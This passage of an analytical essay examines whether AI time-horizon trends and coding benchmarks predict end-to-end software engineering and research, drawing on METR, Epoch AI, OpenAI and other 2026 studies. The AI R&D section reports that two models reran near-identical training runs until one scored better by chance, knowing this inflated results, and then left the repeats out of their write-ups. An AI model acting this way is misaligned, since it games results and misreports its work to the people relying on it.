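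Another criticism is that the time a task takes depends on what the person already knows. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming issues to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance on these issues agreed with the measured horizons only when the researchers used the contractors' times as the task lengths. METR therefore advises readers to think of a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. A 12-hour horizon for such a person could correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work.

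Knowledge also affects which long tasks are hard for a model. A person may spend hours looking up how an unfamiliar program works, while a model trained on its documentation can start at once. METR says agents need to look up fewer things and often write code in one go. A long task may therefore be easy for a model, or a short one hard, for reasons that have little to do with staying on track over a long task. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task avoids this problem, but it is far simpler than real programming.

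Nguyen and Fithian looked for the effect in METR's results for 26 models. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, they fitted a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it rises in a nearly straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

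This weakens the evidence from the trend since 2023, which starts with GPT-4 in the flat region. It doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, which all took place above that region. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.3 months, or every 2 to 5 months across the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon.

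Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the metric misleads people about real work. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that it is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7-hour figure comes from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons, not from a METR measurement.

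A constant 133-fold gap would push forecast dates back by about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 4.3 months per doubling. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This claim is more serious because the delay will keep growing if the slower growth continues. But four months is a short period, and staff may have been giving the models harder work as the models improved.

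### Whether month-long tasks exist

Task length may become a less meaningful measure beyond a few weeks. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several person-years nearly always has to be divided. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

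If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would plan the work and assign the pieces, and others would complete them. The horizon, measured as the time one person would need working alone, could then grow faster than exponentially without any single piece becoming correspondingly harder. Agents have already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

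Cotra doubts this will work for everything, because people on a project benefit from understanding it as a whole in ways they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding to complete it might itself be a two-month task.

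## From test tasks to whole software projects

Each task in METR's suite has written instructions and a fixed scoring procedure, but most software projects have neither. End-to-end software engineering means taking a project from unclear requirements to working, reviewed and maintained code without a human stepping in to fix problems. An agent with a time horizon of a week on METR's tasks may still be unable to do this.

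### What a project adds to a task

Suppose an online furniture shop asks its developers to let business customers pay by invoice. Nobody has said which customers qualify, what happens if they pay late, or whether an order ships before the money arrives. The developers have to notice these gaps and get answers. The shop's program has 400,000 lines, and in eleven places the code assumes that customers have already paid. The developers can add an exception in each place, which is quicker but makes later changes harder, or they can change how the whole program represents payment.

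A colleague then reviews the code and may send it back. The team has to install the new version without losing orders that customers are placing at that moment, and it needs a way to undo the change. A year later the tax rules change, and somebody has to alter code they may never have seen.

Automatic scoring covers little of this. Epoch AI explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, models receive a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Tests like these would give the eleven exceptions and the redesign the same score, because the shop would behave the same way with either. They cannot check a requirement that nobody wrote down, and they run long before anyone has to maintain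 the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a valid solution that works differently. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured what the tests miss. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

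Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

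Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported bug. The mix of these problems varied by model. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The models are also more than a year old. The fixes were small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average.

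Forecasters need to know whether the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing, and METR's study is very weak evidence on this. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence, however, that benchmark scores overstate how much usable code agents produce.

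Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies a similar standard to newer models. Open-source maintainers write criteria for an acceptable change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The tasks are larger than in the previous version, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
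| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The five models' scores were within 8 points of each other on the old version and span 21 points on the new one. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made the criteria stricter as well as the tasks larger, so the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from task size. Cognition says models still struggle to work out what users want, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

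### Developers with and without AI

Another approach is to measure how much faster people work when they have AI tools. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

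Those models could already fix around half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Code that passes tests doesn't always satisfy maintainers, which METR says makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions and had to read the rejected ones too.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. When developers ran several agents at once, it was also hard to measure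 how long a task had taken.

The original result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI tools, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points still stands. Estimates from staff surveys at AI companies, such as Anthropic's fourfold gain in productivity, could contain similar errors.

### Rebuilding a whole program

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests agents on much larger pieces of work. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at example tests. The new program must then produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds to thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen.

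The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times faster than a person working 40 hours a week. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the task counts as unsolved under the strict rule because they failed the remaining one, which involved a rarely used command for editing dates.

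The paper's overall result, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), is that at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests for four more. Single models did less well. Opus 4.7 led at launch with a solve rate of 56%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks.

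The models had probably seen some of the original programs during pretraining. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain the results.

MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can write and organise a large program over days without help. It leaves out the hardest parts of the furniture shop's problem, because the agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the original. The agent also doesn't have to consult customers, fit its work into old code or prepare for future changes. A METR employee, replying to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, called MirrorCode less representative than METR's existing tasks and said models had partly saturated it while it was still in development.

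### Delegated work inside OpenAI

Companies can also record how agents do on the work that staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, did this for the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
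|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the two rows stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and success falls along METR's logistic curve, the rates imply that the 50% time horizon rose from very roughly 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, close to METR's estimate of 4.3 months since 2023. But even the October horizon is far shorter than the working week that recent models reach on METR's tasks.

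Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so choosing better tasks could explain part of the rise. The scoring has limits too. In an earlier September report, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably removed much of the work that is hard to check. In that report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

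*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves models to users. The furniture shop's problem is much more like writing inference code than monitoring a training run.

### Research without an answer key

AI research is a useful comparison because researchers often don't know at the start what a good result would look like. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better method for the later stages of training. The baseline was SDPO, a method published too recently for either model to have seen it.

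Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. The method seems to be copied from older ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats and Sol's left them out, so a person would have had to check everything.

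Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO still scored below the original result, as did Fable 5 when it was given the paper. The difficulty was therefore in carrying out a research idea as well as in coming up with it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

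The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, with human help only on logistics such as passwords and a bug in the agent software. Their research judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and each spent less than half its budget. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the study. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults.

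Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the reviewers' complaints were specific, and the agents had already found many of the same flaws with their own reviewing tools. The agents didn't recognise which flaws were serious enough to require a new approach.

### The case for extrapolating

People who expect the trends to reach whole projects argue that sceptics have often been wrong about the next step. Commentators announced in 2024 that pretraining had plateaued, and others expected progress to slow once RL had caught up with pretraining. The 2026 figures show neither slowdown. In a smaller example, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 11 of their collaborators before the experiment, and 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents resolved all but one.

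Companies can also train models for longer work. Rebuilding a program suits RL because each target program provides many automatic checks, and the agent still has to produce one coherent program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this argument about ProgramBench, a set of 200 such tasks that Meta released in May 2026. *ProgramGym* (2026) scales up similar environments for training. On this view, when models lack a skill, it is mostly because they haven't had an environment to train it in. Developers could add simulated customers who give vague instructions, or reward code that meets maintainers' criteria.

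The most ambitious argument is that if agents contribute more to each new generation of models, progress could speed up even if the supply of chips doesn't grow faster. METR thinks help from AI explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

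The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies heavily on this argument in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

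The 2026 evidence supports part of this case. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months on work that its staff wanted done, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. Past predictions of a wall have failed, which is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work for vague requirements or research judgement. The AI Futures forecast depends on this happening within about a year, though the models of mid-2026 had shown little sign of it. Measures of agent use don't settle the matter either. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks the value of the tokens researchers use, and a researcher can use ten times as many tokens without getting ten times as much done.

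### The case against

Critics reply that researchers have fitted nearly all of these curves to tasks whose answers a computer can check. RL improves performance on what the checker rewards, and no checker can score whether a question is worth asking or whether a design will still make sense in two years.

Two results from 2026 closely fit this objection. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception. The methods were judged on public benchmarks, and the agents' best ones beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The same model wrote the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected. The rejected projects were also much longer, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

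Uncheckable work can become checkable, however. Maintainers' judgement looked impossible to automate until people wrote it down as criteria. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI judge of research could drive quick progress through RL. Their built-in reviewing tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, though an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early ones. Both papers under review were bad, so nobody knows whether the stricter tool can recognise a good one. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on ordinary office tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, judged by the standards the organisation applies to people. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier attempt.

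Reliability is a separate objection. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks, an agent has the same independent chance of finishing each one unaided, and a person rescues it whenever it fails:

| Chance of finishing each task unaided | 46% | 79% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rescues per project | 10.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the project needs no rescue | under 0.0001% | 0.9% | 36% | 82% |

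At a 46% success rate, the agent completes nine of the twenty tasks alone, which helps a team greatly but is far from completing the whole project. Real agents can retry failed tasks, and their failures cluster on hard problems, so the bottom row is too pessimistic for easy projects.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. A fault that deletes customer records once in a thousand updates would hardly affect a 50% or 80% time horizon. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 updates in a row without a fault. None of the 2026 studies has close to that many trials on long tasks, so the evidence doesn't show whether rare failures are falling as fast as common ones.

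Critics also argue that the time people spend checking the work limits the speed-up. In a hypothetical 100-hour project, developers spend 50 hours writing code, 20 on requirements and design, 20 on review and 10 on deployment. If agents write the code ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. If agents write the code ten times faster but review takes twice as long because the code is unfamiliar or less trustworthy, the project takes 75 hours, a speed-up of 1.3.

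Similarly, OpenAI wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Checking AI output already shows signs of becoming one. After OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Agents that hide weak results, as Sol and Fable 5 did, require more checking. This bottleneck would shrink if AI reviewers became trustworthy, so it limits how fast people can use agents today more than what agents will eventually be able to do.

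The last objection is that gains in one kind of work don't carry over evenly to others. RL on mathematics often brought little improvement elsewhere, and OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25% show similar unevenness in practical work. An average can rise quickly while the weakest skill, which may be what delays a project, hardly improves. The published summaries don't show how fast success at writing inference code has risen since March, which would be more informative here than the average.

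### Disagreements about measurement and about mechanism

Some of these disputes are about what people have measured. Recent models can complete tasks in METR's suite that take people about a working week, but OpenAI's figures imply 2.2 hours, which is 18 times shorter. The suite's clear instructions may explain most of the gap, or OpenAI's researchers may delegate harder work than the company's estimates of human time suggest. Running the same agents on both kinds of task, while timing human attempts and counting every time a person has to rescue an agent, would do much to settle the question. If the ratio stays constant and the length of task that models can manage doubles every five months, the gap delays whole projects by about 21 months. Repeating the patch review with 2026 models would show whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is growing or shrinking.

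Optimists think RL on enough realistic environments will also produce judgement, and that AI's help with research will compound. Critics think judgement needs feedback that no automatic checker can supply, so it will lag further behind as coding improves. Better measurements of today's models won't settle this disagreement, but testing models with much better coding scores could. If the optimists are right, those models should also write much better papers in tests like Kirgis and colleagues'. The group plans to repeat its evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
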